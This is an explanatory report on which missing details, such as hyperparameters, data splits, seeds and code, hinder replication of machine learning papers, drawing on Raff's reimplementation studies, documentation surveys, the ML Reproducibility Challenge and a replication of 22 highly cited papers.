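# Which missing details block replication of machine learning papers: evidence from reproducibility studies

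## What does it mean to replicate a machine learning paper, and what can the paper leave out?

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A typical paper describes a method and reports its score on one or more datasets, such as the share of photographs the program labelled correctly. Replicating the paper means running its experiment again to see whether it produces the same score, or at least the same conclusion.

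Replicating a machine learning paper should be easier than replicating work in most sciences, since the experiment runs on computers and the researchers could share every instruction, but often they don't. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* that many papers lack the openness, data or code needed to make them reproducible even in principle.

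Most of the gaps are *accidental omissions*, details that authors leave out through oversight, lack of space or a belief that they do not matter. Occasionally authors use *redaction*, deliberately withholding a detail to make a result harder to reproduce because someone could misuse it. They can combine redaction with *managed access*, giving the withheld details only to approved people under stated conditions. Replication studies deal almost entirely with accidental omissions, so applying their lessons to redaction requires a further argument.

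### From raw images to a reported accuracy

Suppose a team trains a program to classify images from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The team reports that the program labels 94% of unseen images correctly, and a second team wants to get the same figure.

The first team began by dividing the images into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings and a test set for the final score. CIFAR-10 comes with a fixed test set of 10,000 images but no validation set. The team might have held back 5,000 training images without saying which ones, or whether it put them back before the final training run. Datasets also change over time, so Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, want authors to state the dataset version and which samples are in each set.

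Splitting is part of *data preparation*, which also includes selecting, cleaning and transforming the data before training. At this stage the team may also have rescaled the pixel values and added flipped or shifted copies of the images. Even a full list of these steps may not be enough to replicate the work, because their order may matter. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, gives the example of MNIST, a classic collection of handwritten digits. Its makers found each digit's centre of mass and moved the digit to the middle of the frame, and swapping those two steps might change the result.

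The team then picks the architecture, which is the layers of the neural network and how they connect. A name such as ResNet-50 (a widely used image network with 50 layers) specifies most of the architecture but not all of it. The team also picks *hyperparameters*, which are settings chosen before training rather than learned from data. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights. A paper may give the starting learning rate but omit the schedule for lowering it.

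*Code-level details*, a level below these, are choices present in the program but usually absent from the paper. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) collected refinements that earlier authors had mentioned only briefly or left in their source code, such as a changed stride in one layer (how many pixels its filter moves at a time). Together they raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, from 75.3% to 79.29%, ahead of newer architectures with standard training. That gain combines changes to the network with changes to its training, so measuring the effect of one omitted detail requires an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or changes a single component and compares the results.

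Training also involves chance, because the program sets the initial weights at random and shuffles the images. A *random seed*, the number that fixes these random choices, lets someone repeat the run. The seed has little effect on ordinary accuracy. *Learning to be Reproducible* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points across repeated training runs of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), Picard (2021) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 50 seeds and found a gap of 0.5 points between the best and the worst. Researchers widely treat half a point on ImageNet as a significant improvement. An unreported seed cannot explain a replication that scores ten points low, but it can determine whether one method narrowly beats another. Other measures vary much more with the seed. *On the Extreme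 Variance* found a gap of 83 points across only ten seeds in certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small disturbances will not change the network's answer.

Two training runs with the same seed can still differ, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most training, split long sums into thousands of parallel calculations, and different chips combine the results in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a training run that outsiders can audit step by step, points out that a run can repeat perfectly on its own GPU and still disagree with the identical run on another model of GPU. The "deterministic mode" in common training software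 ensures only that a run repeats on the same machine. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025) notes that differences between library versions add further variation.

Such differences can grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen, who showed that changing one bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. Two very different models may still have similar scores, though. The spread in scores depends partly on the data. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about three percentage points over 80 runs of ResNet-50 on a very small training set, and attributes the variation to low-level GPU operations.

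The last step is the *evaluation code*, the program that turns a model's outputs into the reported score. The improved ResNet-50 above scores 79.29% if only its first guess counts and 94.63% if the right answer can be any of its first five guesses. Authors usually state which score they mean. Semmelrock and colleagues list lapses that are harder to spot, including failing to specify a metric properly and reporting the best of many runs instead of an average.

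Gundersen doubts that a more careful paper could close all these gaps, because a fairly complex experiment involves a huge amount of detail, papers have length limits, and written language is "a poor replacement for code". He cites Tian and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the results of DeepMind's Go-playing programs and found several details missing from the first paper.

### Rerunning code, and writing it again

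The second team can proceed in two ways. In a *rerun*, it runs the authors' released code and data to regenerate their numbers. In an *independent reproduction*, it obtains the results with its own code, written without consulting the authors' code.

Omissions from the text matter far more to an independent reproduction than to a rerun. A rerun uses the original code, which already contains every undocumented choice and mistake, so it would produce the 94% again even if a bug in the evaluation code had inflated it. Reruns fail for other reasons, such as a missing file or an outdated library. A team reproducing the paper independently has to guess each missing detail. If it gets 89%, either the original claim or one of the guesses may be wrong.

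The kind of replication a second team can attempt depends on the paper's *artifacts*, which are the code, data, trained weights, configuration files and anything else the authors release besides the paper. Gundersen sorts replications into four levels by the material they use.

| Level | Material from the authors | The second team's position |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | Paper only | Finds or collects images and writes all the code |
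| R2 Code | Paper and code | Runs the authors' program on images it has to find |
| R3 Data | Paper and data | Writes its own program for the same images |
| R4 Experiment | Paper, code and data | Can rerun the experiment as it stood |

Replications further down the table take less work, but their success proves less. A successful R4 rerun supports the claim only for one program on one dataset, whereas a successful R1 replication shows that the method works beyond both. The older three-level scale from Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) runs the opposite way, with R1 for the case where authors share everything.

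Gundersen also distinguishes three standards for how closely a result has to match. The strictest requires the same outcome, meaning that the second team's program assigns the same label to every test image. If the labels differ but the same analysis of error rates leads to the same interpretation, the experiment is "analysis reproducible". The loosest standard, "interpretation reproducible", requires only the same conclusion, for example that the new method beats the old one. A team that gets 93.8% instead of 94% fails the first standard but may well meet the other two.

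Researchers disagree about what "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, use "reproducibility" when a different team gets the results with the authors' code and data, and "replicability" when a different team works with different code or data. For Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, "replicability" means that another group builds its own artifacts and follows the original set-up, and "reproducibility" means that it changes the method or the data as well. They add that the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, has revised its own definitions. Gundersen doesn't distinguish between the two words. The terms "rerun" and "independent reproduction" avoid this conflict, and "replication" can cover both.

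### What authors document

Some researchers attempt the replication themselves. Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) reports attempts to replicate 22 highly cited ones. Other researchers read papers and count what the authors documented, without running anything. This takes less work, so these surveys cover many more papers.

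Gundersen and Kjensmo took 100 papers from each of four meetings of the AAAI and IJCAI conferences between 2013 and 2016. Of the 400 papers, 325 reported experiments. For each of these, they recorded 16 yes-or-no variables: five on the method, four on the data and seven on the experiment. A paper's overall score was the average of its three group scores. A paper with one of the five method items (pseudocode, an informal outline of the program), two of the four data items and two of the seven experiment items would score (1/5 + 2/4 + 2/7) ÷ 3, or about 0.33.

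No paper documented everything, and the average score was 0.24. The scoring rules partly explain this. A paper got credit for its research problem, goal or hypothesis only if the authors named it explicitly, so it could lose marks for phrasing that would not slow a replicator down. Papers scored well on experiment set-up, which includes hyperparameters, but Gundersen and Kjensmo note that they did not try to reproduce any results, so they could not confirm that the descriptions were detailed enough to run the experiments. People have nevertheless read the survey's results as a success rate. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, for example, say it estimated reproducibility at 26%, though only "indirectly".

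McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019) annotated over 300 papers by hand for *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*. Authors had released code for about 13% of the health papers, 37% of the computer vision papers and 50% of the language processing papers. McDermott and colleagues warned that released code may not run, may omit critical details or may fail to produce the reported results.

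The largest survey, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., June 2026), used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. It checked the experimental papers, 92% of the total, for pseudocode, open code, open datasets, dataset splits, hardware, software versions and experiment set-up.

| Share of experimental papers | 2014 | 2024 |
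|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open datasets | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| All seven items | 0.1% | 1.7% |

Authors share far more than they used to, but the reproducibility checklists that conferences introduced from 2019 onwards do not seem to be the reason. Coakley and colleagues compared the trend in each item at each conference before and after its checklist or guideline was introduced. The rate of improvement rose in only 15 of 35 cases, no more than expected by chance.

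They also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. This is the figure most likely to travel, and it needs care, because they inferred it from documentation and did not test it by replicating papers. The formula takes two success rates from the 22-paper replication and applies them to every year:

estimated rate = 0.86 × (share with open code and data) + 0.33 × (share with open data only)

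For 2014 that gives 0.86 × 11% + 0.33 × 57%, or 28%, and for 2024 it gives 0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27%, or 64%. (The share of papers with both code and data is also 64%, by coincidence.) The two rates are fixed, so the estimate changes only when sharing changes. It also assumes that no paper on private data can be reproduced. The 0.86 rate comes from six successes in seven papers and the 0.33 rate from five in fifteen, counting partial successes. By the Wilson formula, which Coakley and colleagues use for their uncertainty range, the 95% intervals are roughly 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%. They call the estimate "highly uncertain," so the rise in reproducibility is a reasonable guess, though the rise in sharing is solid.

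The seven items are also less detailed than the steps of the image classifier. A paper counts as having open data just by using CIFAR-10. A link to code counts whether or not it works, and partial code counts as much as a complete repository. Seeds, data preparation and evaluation code have no item of their own. The closest item to evaluation code was one for the code that runs the experiments, but Coakley and colleagues dropped it because too few papers in their hand-labelled set had such code. In a check on 160 papers, human readers agreed with only 76% of the model's "yes" answers about experiment set-ups.

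Better items would not solve the main problem, which is that a documentation count does not record replication failures. It can show that authors rarely give software versions, but not that anyone got stuck without them. A replicator may guess a missing batch size correctly at the first try, or find it in an earlier paper by the same group, while one unmentioned preparation step can make a replication fail even if the paper includes every item counted. Counts also give each item equal weight, so in the 2018 survey a missing research question lowers a paper's score as much as missing pseudocode. Omissions may also be correlated. If authors who release code also tend to describe their data carefully, a count cannot separate the effects of the two habits. To find out which omission blocked a replication, someone has to attempt it and write down where it stalled, or take a working program and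 change one detail at a time.

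## What predicted success in large reimplementation efforts?

Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, spent years writing his own versions of published algorithms, mostly for JSAT, a software library he maintains. He kept notes on the papers. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), he used those notes to examine which features of a paper were associated with successful reproduction. The study covers 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017, all of which he first tried to reproduce between 2012 and 2017.

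Raff kept every attempt independent by excluding any paper whose authors' code he had looked at before succeeding. He also excluded papers by people he knew well. The rule about code may inflate the success rate, because a paper he could reproduce only after opening the code would be excluded instead of counted as a failure.

Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For very large effects, he required only the same order of magnitude, so a 300-fold speed-up would confirm a claim of 700-fold. If a paper ranked its method against others, about 90% of the rankings had to match. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones, and he judged results such as generated images by eye. By these criteria, he reproduced 162 papers (63.5%) and failed to reproduce 93.

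All of these results come from one implementer, Raff. He could not reproduce any of the six Bayesian papers or the four on fairness, but he reproduced 27 of the 28 on deep learning, and he warns that this may reflect his own background. In a later essay for The Gradient, *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, he calls his success rate a lower bound, because specialists might succeed where he failed. The rate may also be too high, because he chose papers that interested him, and a sizable share described well-known algorithms that others had already reimplemented many times. For those, he could consult lecture notes when the paper left something out. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), one referee named the biased sample as the study's main weakness.

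### Features that went with success

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper, which took about 20 minutes per paper. They ranged from simple counts, such as the number of authors, to openly subjective judgments, such as whether the paper looked intimidating. He then tested each feature separately for a relationship with success. Ten met the usual threshold for significance, meaning that a relationship that strong would arise less than 5% of the time if the feature were irrelevant. The table gives success rates for five of these ten, calculated from his counts.

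| Feature | Category | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Readability (readings needed) | One | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| | Two or three | 70 of 78 (90%) |
| | Four or five | 33 of 57 (58%) |
| | Six or more | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Hyperparameters | Specified | 138 of 192 (72%) |
| | Partly specified | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| | Not specified | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Pseudocode | None | 58 of 79 (73%) |
| | Terse steps | 23 of 57 (40%) |
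| | Ordinary | 67 of 102 (66%) |
| | Close to real code | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Computing needed | Desktop | 135 of 213 (63%) |
| | Consumer GPU | 24 of 29 (83%) |
| | Server | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| | Cluster | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Emphasis | Experiments | 66 of 80 (83%) |
| | Both | 65 of 91 (71%) |
| | Theory | 31 of 84 (37%) |

Readability has by far the strongest relationship with success, but Raff measured it by counting how many times he had to read a paper before he felt he had implemented the whole algorithm and had only bugs left to fix. The score therefore depends on how the implementation went. A well-written paper with one missing step could need a sixth reading and be graded "low", so the score reflects many of the omissions that the other features were meant to detect. Papers that were hard to implement often never became working programs, but the score doesn't identify what made them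 hard.

The hyperparameter result is the most direct evidence about the effect of omitting a particular detail. Raff counted hyperparameters as specified if the paper gave the final values for each dataset, or gave the range and the method for choosing within it. Papers that specified them were successfully reimplemented almost twice as often as papers that did not. Authors who specify hyperparameters may also be more careful in general, which could explain part of the gap. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues reached a contrary finding on hyperparameters when they replicated 22 papers.

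Missing hyperparameters explain only a minority of Raff's failures. Of the 93 papers he failed to reproduce, 54 had fully specified their hyperparameters. If the 63 papers with missing or partial hyperparameters had succeeded at the same 72% rate as the rest, he would have reproduced about 21 more, leaving more than 70 failures with some other cause.

Raff reproduced none of the ten papers that needed a cluster, a small sample, even though he had access to clusters. He suspects that software for distributed machine learning was immature or that the papers left out how the machines were organised and the jobs scheduled, but he could not tell which. He credits his success with papers that needed GPUs to libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which make the chips easier to use and may have helped even with older papers. Success also fell with program length. He reproduced 80% of the papers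 whose algorithm took at most 500 lines of code and 47% of those that took more than 1,500.

The other two results concern layout. Papers with more tables per page succeeded more often, though the number of graphs made no significant difference. Raff attributes this to tables giving exact numbers to aim for, which are hard to read off a curve. Papers with more equations per page succeeded less often. The papers he needed to read only once had 2.25 equations per page, compared with 3.6 to 3.9 in the other groups. The relationships with tables and equations are the weakest of the ten. With 26 tests, one or two features should pass the 5% threshold by chance. The other eight relationships would still pass the standard stricter threshold that allows for this (0.05 ÷ 26, or about 0.002), but these two would not.

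### Why terse pseudocode did worse than none

Raff reproduced 73% of the papers that had no pseudocode and only 40% of the papers with what he calls "step-code", a short list of high-level steps that depend on other parts of the paper.

A step in such a list might read "update the weights with equation 7, then prune the result as in section 4." Equation 7 may use a symbol defined two pages earlier, and section 4 may cover several kinds of pruning. The reader has to assemble the procedure from fragments, and if none of them explains how two steps connect, the gap is easy to miss because the list looks complete. Authors who don't use pseudocode have to describe the process in prose, which at least presents the steps in order. Raff's readability scores fit this account. He needed four or more readings for 77% of the step-code papers and for 41% of the papers without pseudocode.

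Another possible explanation is that authors leave out pseudocode when the method is simple. Raff could not exclude this in his first analysis because he examined each feature separately. In his later analysis of reproduction times, described below, he accounted for the algorithm's difficulty and still found that papers without pseudocode did well and papers with step-code did badly. The quality of the description therefore probably matters, but a paper with step-code would fully satisfy a checklist that covers only whether pseudocode is present.

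### Features that made no difference

Raff reproduced 68% of the papers whose authors had released code and 59% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He recalls in his Gradient essay that when he presented the work, half of the people who commented were sure that released code would predict success, and the other half thought it obviously would not.

Raff never used the released code, so he was testing whether authors who release code also write papers that are easier to implement. He saw reasons to expect either answer, since such authors might care more about reproduction or might leave details out of the paper because readers can find them in the code. The result does not show that code is useless to someone who opens it. It also does not rule out a moderate relationship, because a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 points in favour of papers without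 code to 21 points in favour of papers with it.

Public data made no significant difference either (65% against 59%), though Raff counted a paper as having public data if any one of its datasets was public. Papers with an appendix were reproduced slightly less often than papers without one (59% against 66%), which was also not a significant difference. It is a little surprising that appendices didn't help, because the papers Raff found hardest to read were three to six pages shorter than the others on average, and he suspects that page limits lead authors to leave out details of the method. If so, authors were not using their appendices to include those details.

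The year of publication had no relationship with success. Raff notes that this could mean there is no reproducibility crisis or that there has been one for decades. Most of the papers he tried to reimplement date from 2000 or later, so the comparison with the 1980s and 1990s rests on relatively few papers. The year he first tried a paper had no relationship with success either, which suggests that his growing experience did not distort the other results.

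### When authors answered questions

Raff emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers for which at least one author replied, but only one of the 24 for which nobody replied.

| | Reproduced | Not reproduced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An author replied | 22 | 4 | 85% |
| No author replied | 1 | 23 | 4% |
| Not contacted | 139 | 66 | 68% |

The odds of success were 22 to 4 (5.5) with a reply and 1 to 23 (about 0.043) without one, which gives an odds ratio of about 126. This estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on the single success without a reply. With two successes among those 24 attempts, the ratio would have been about 60. A standard 95% interval runs from roughly 13 to 1,200, and even the low end is a very strong association.

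Raff's replication rates of 63.5% and 85% describe different sets of papers, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the authors' replies helped. The 63.5% covers all 255 papers, including 205 whose authors he never contacted, in many cases presumably because he didn't need to. The 50 he asked about had given him trouble, and he reproduced only 46% of them, compared with 68% of the rest. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) nonetheless reports that the authors' help increases the replication rate from 63.5% to 85%, treating the difference as evidence that the replies supplied the missing details and so made the papers reproducible.

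Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that authors may have been more willing to help when they knew their results would hold up. They add that large replication projects in other fields have not found a similar benefit from involving the original authors, and cite Many Labs 4, a psychology study. Raff mentions that a reply may simply have encouraged him to keep trying.

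Selection could explain the whole gap, though, only if author replies separated reproducible papers from irreproducible ones almost perfectly, and Raff says he rarely suspected a result of being false. The replies probably did help with a good number of papers, but the size of the effect can't be measured from these data. A study could measure it by choosing at random which authors to contact. Raff also recorded whether someone replied, but the study has no tally of what the replies contained, which makes it harder to tell which omissions matter.

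### The causes Raff remembered

Raff did not write down at the time why each attempt failed, and he regrets it. What he offers instead is a list from memory of four main reasons:

1. The notation or language was unclear, so that he could not follow a part of the algorithm or could read it in more than one way.
2. The authors had left out a step of the algorithm altogether.
3. The paper gave a loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) but not its gradient, the set of derivatives that tells the program how to adjust the weights. Raff had to derive the gradient himself, and his results did not match.
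4. Hyperparameters or similar details were missing. He believed that his program followed the description, but some apparently minor setting made a large difference.

The list has no counts, so we can't tell which cause was most common. It does fit the statistics, since only the fourth item is about hyperparameters, and unclear or missing steps would explain why so many papers with full hyperparameters still failed. The third item has probably become rarer because current deep learning libraries compute gradients automatically. Random seeds, data preparation and evaluation code are not on the list, but none of the 26 features measured them, so their absence is weak evidence that they don't matter. Raff also accepted results within 10% of the published ones, which would have hidden small differences due to seeds.

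### How long reproduction took

One of Raff's successful reimplementations took four and a half years of on-and-off work. If he had stopped after four years, he would have counted the paper as a failure. In a yes-or-no record, it looks the same as a paper that took a weekend. A NeurIPS referee asked him to report how long the implementations had taken, and he responded with a second study, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2021).

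Survival analysis comes from medicine, where researchers study how long patients live after a diagnosis. Some patients are still alive when the study ends. Their full survival times are unknown, but dropping them would bias the results, so the researchers record them as *censored*: they survived at least this long. In Raff's version the event is a successful reproduction, and a paper "survives" for as long as it resists. A paper he never reproduced is censored, as one that might have yielded to more work. (He had already suggested this view in 2019, with the attempts to reproduce OpenAI's language model GPT-2, whose developers had withheld details on purpose, as his example.)

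He took the start dates from his reference manager and the end dates from the history of his code on GitHub. This gave him times for 90 of the 162 successes. The median was 53.5 days, but the average was 218.8 because a few papers took years. He had no times for the 93 failures, so he assumed he had worked on each for at least the average time of a success and entered them all as censored at 218.8 days. Using the median instead gave similar results. He left out the 72 successes without dates, so failures make up half of the data in this study, compared with 36% in the first.

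The quantity that the analysis estimates is the *hazard*, the chance of success in the next short period for a paper that has resisted so far. Raff used a Cox model, the standard tool, which assumes that each feature multiplies the hazard by a constant factor:

hazard at time *t* = baseline hazard at time *t* × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here each *x* is a feature of the paper and each β is an estimated weight. The factor exp(β) is the hazard ratio. Suppose an average paper, still unreproduced on day 100, has a 1% chance of being reproduced the next day. A feature with a hazard ratio of 2 would raise that chance to about 2%, and a ratio of 0.5 would lower it to 0.5%.

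| Feature | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| One reading needed | 4.46 |
| Two or three readings | 2.70 |
| Four or five readings | 0.85 |
| Six or more readings | 0.27 |
| No pseudocode | 1.97 |
| Terse steps | 0.52 |
| Ordinary pseudocode | 0.98 |
| Pseudocode close to real code | 0.97 |
| Both theory and experiments | 1.57 |
| Mainly theory | 0.73 |
| Hyperparameters specified | 1.03 |
| Hyperparameters not specified | 0.87 |

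Raff's model estimates that, on any given day, an unreproduced paper in the most readable group was about sixteen times as likely to be reproduced as one in the least readable group. Raff describes such ratios as changes in time, for example that excellent readability cut reproduction time by a factor of 4.46. That is correct only if the hazard, the chance that a still-unreproduced paper is reproduced that day, stays the same from day to day.

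The last two rows are surprising. In the first study, specifying the hyperparameters was associated with nearly double the success rate, but here it had almost no effect on the hazard, and the difference was not statistically significant. A likely reason is that this model considers all the features together, including the number of readings. If missing settings forced Raff to reread a paper, the readability score would already account for their effect. The smaller dataset may also have weakened the relationship. Either way, the evidence that hyperparameters matter in their own right is weaker than the first study alone suggests.

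Raff then fitted a more flexible version of the model, built from decision trees, which can capture effects that rise and then level off. It better predicted which of two papers he would reproduce first, scoring 0.80 against the earlier model's 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5. Hyperparameters did rank among the important features in this version. Longer papers took less time to reproduce, up to about 35 pages, which supports his complaint about page limits. Papers with at least one graph per page took slightly longer. Papers with no equations also took longer, while those with a moderate number, up to about five per page, took less time, a more complicated relationship than in the first study.

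Raff also reimplemented papers with released code faster, even though he had not looked at the code. He suspects this is because he worked harder on a paper when he was confident that the result was real. If he is right, some of the other relationships may also depend on his motivation.

Raff also found that reproduction times had been rising for papers published since 2005. He reads this as some support for the idea of a growing crisis, which his first study had not found. The evidence is slight, because the simpler model showed no effect of publication year and the times are calendar days for one person, who may have changed jobs or worked on several papers at once. Raff stresses these problems and asks for studies with many implementers. He estimates that 125 people working under the same conditions would put in a combined thousand years of effort.

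### The reproducibility challenges

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is the closest thing to a study with many implementers. Joelle Pineau of McGill University started it in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Teams pick a recent paper, try to reproduce it and write a report. Professors have often assigned the challenge as a final course project, so most implementers are students. According to *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), nine of the 23 reports accepted in the 2020 edition came from a single course at the University of Amsterdam.

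The challenge's results are hard to compare with those of Raff's study. Participants may use the authors' code, and many do, so the reports mix reruns with independent reproductions. Many teams also drop out before submitting a report. For the 2019 edition at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues report that teams from 73 institutions signed up for 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted, and that 84 reports reached review. *ICLR Reproducibility Challenge 2019* (Pineau, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) reports that 90 teams took part at ICLR earlier that year, 26 submitted a report and the journal ReScience C published four. Some of the missing teams may have got stuck, and others may only have reached the end of their academic term. The published reports would not include a team that gave up because of a missing detail.

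Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues decline to turn the reports into a success rate, writing that most of the findings do not lend themselves to such a coarse summary. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which introduces a test of whether AI agents can rerun published code, illustrates the difficulty with a manual review of 44 reports from the 2022 challenge. In 28 of them the team had both the original code and all the data, yet ten of those 28 papers reproduced only partially. One of the ten reports confirmed the original hypothesis but reached a noticeably different best accuracy, and Raff might have counted that paper as a success. The other 18 make up 64%, but this can't be compared with Raff's almost identical success rate, because these teams had the code and had got as far as submitting a report. Many of the 18 teams also had to deal with errors, outdated packages or poor documentation in the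 code they received.

Unlike Raff, the participants wrote down what had held them up. From 2020 the report template had sections on what was easy and what was difficult, and Akella, Koop and Alhoori (2023), in *Laying foundations to quantify the "Effort of Reproducibility"*, read these sections in 70 published reports from the 2020 and 2021 editions. The most common difficulties were missing steps of the algorithm or details of the architecture, and missing "nuance details". The other two categories were unclear notation or poorly documented code, and insufficient mathematics. The four categories match the four causes Raff listed from memory almost one for one, which lends his list some support from dozens of other implementers. Missing hyperparameters appear in a separate section on what limited the evaluation, together with a lack of computing power.

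Akella and colleagues treat all 70 reports as successful reproductions, so their findings concern delay and extra work and cannot show which omissions prevent reproduction. Participants most often credited the original authors' code and other artifacts with making the work easy.

Akella and colleagues also ran a program that groups words that tend to occur together, and concluded from one group that contact with the authors was an important help. That conclusion is probably mistaken, so it shouldn't be counted as support for Raff's result on replies. The words in the group were "correspondence", "addressed", "peer-review" and "copyright", which seem to come from standard text in ReScience C articles. The journal prints a copyright line on the first page of its articles, followed by a notice that begins "Correspondence should be addressed to".

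Individual cases give better evidence on that point. The organisers encouraged teams to ask authors about hyperparameters and fine points of their code, and Pineau, Sinha and colleagues describe a team that checked the hyperparameters for variational sparse coding with its authors on the public review site. The team's report was one of the four published that year. Such cases show that authors can quickly fill a gap in a paper, but not how often the gap would otherwise have prevented replication.

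The challenge has since moved further away from pass-or-fail verdicts. *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* (Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues, 2023) describes a round that accepted 45 of 74 reports and encouraged participants to go beyond running the code provided. *MLRC 2026*, a NeurIPS announcement from May 2026, states that a paper is never simply reproducible or not, and that the most insightful reports tested particular claims in new settings. This approach makes reports on single papers more informative, but it's harder to combine them to determine which omissions matter.

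In 2026 the challenge became an official part of NeurIPS and accepted 16 papers for presentation in Sydney on 10 December. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists two pairs of reports by different teams, each pair on the same original paper. One pair studied a fairness method called FACTER, and the other studied how to interpret bilinear MLPs, a type of neural network. Comparing the reports within each pair is one way to find out how much success depends on the implementer, which Raff could not do alone.

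## How much do released code and data make up for gaps in the text?

Raff never opened the authors' code, so his study could not measure how much using it helps. Gundersen and colleagues' replication of highly cited papers gives a rough measure. They started with the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, then dropped eight of the 30 that would have required collecting new data or finding special hardware. Of the remaining 22, seven came with code and data and 15 with data only. The team used the authors' code when it was available and otherwise wrote their own. They spent at most 40 hours of focused work on each paper and never contacted its authors, because they held that the documentation should be enough.

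### Results with and without code

Gundersen and colleagues define an experiment as one method run on one dataset, and most of the papers contain several. They counted an experiment as reproduced if its outcome was identical to the original or led to the same conclusion. A paper was a success if they reproduced every experiment they completed, a partial success if they reproduced some, and a failure if they reproduced none. If they could not complete any experiment, they recorded no result for the paper.

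| Material | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Data only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

(The Gundersen and colleagues preprint labels several of these papers differently in one table. In the published version the tables agree.)

Counting partial successes, replication succeeded for 86% of the papers with code and data and 33% of those with data only. If code made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time in a sample this small. Full successes alone were five of seven against one of 15, and a gap at least that large would turn up about 0.4% of the time. So the code very probably helped, though the study is too small to show how much.

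The grouping also favours the papers with code. When the code covered only some of a paper's experiments, the team attempted only those. It moved papers into the data-only group if their data preparation was complicated and had to be rebuilt from scratch. Two other papers had released their programs only in compiled form, which a computer can run but a person can't read. The team counted these as data-only too, and both attempts failed. That is reasonable for a study of readable code, but an author filling in a conference checklist might well say that the code was available. If those two papers were counted as having code, the success rates would be 67% with code and 38% without.

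"Success" also means less than it suggests, because it covers only the experiments that the team completed. The team completed 19 of the 55 experiments in the five fully successful papers with code, including just one of ten in one paper. One data-only paper counted as a partial success although the team completed only eight of its 68 experiments and reproduced one. The team completed every experiment in only three of the 22 papers, none of which had code, and ran out of time on 12.

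This matters for one of the study's main conclusions, that it makes no difference if some code is missing as long as authors share the rest. For four of the seven papers with code, missing code was the recorded reason the team could not finish. The study left the blocked experiments out of its calculation, so a paper could still count as a success. This supports a more modest finding, that partial code was enough to confirm part of a paper.

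Gundersen and colleagues cite three other studies that ran published code and could repeat only 25%, 26% and 32% of the work they selected. One of these, by Arvan, Pina and Parde, covered eight papers on language processing. The 86% that Gundersen's team reached is probably near the top of what a reader can expect from released code, because the team wrote missing pieces itself, accepted partial successes, and tested papers that were among the most cited in the field.

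### The problems behind the failures

Unlike Raff, the team recorded problems as it worked, and it found 69 problems of 20 types. The table shows every type that affected at least three papers, plus compiled code. "Failed" includes papers with no result. The failure counts are calculated from the team's published rates.

| Problem | Where it lies | Papers affected | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|---|
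| Ambiguous description of the implementation | Text | 12 | 7 (58%) |
| Ambiguous description of the experiment | Text | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| Hyperparameters or other settings missing | Text | 6 | 2 (33%) |
| Ambiguous description of the method | Text | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| Dataset online differs from the one specified | Data | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| Training, validation and test split not described | Data | 4 | 4 (100%) |
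| Prepared version of the data not shared | Data | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| Code for the method but not the experiments | Code | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| Random seeds not specified | Code | 4 | 0 (0%) |
| Unclear which version of the code applies | Code | 3 | 0 (0%) |
| Code only in compiled form | Code | 2 | 2 (100%) |

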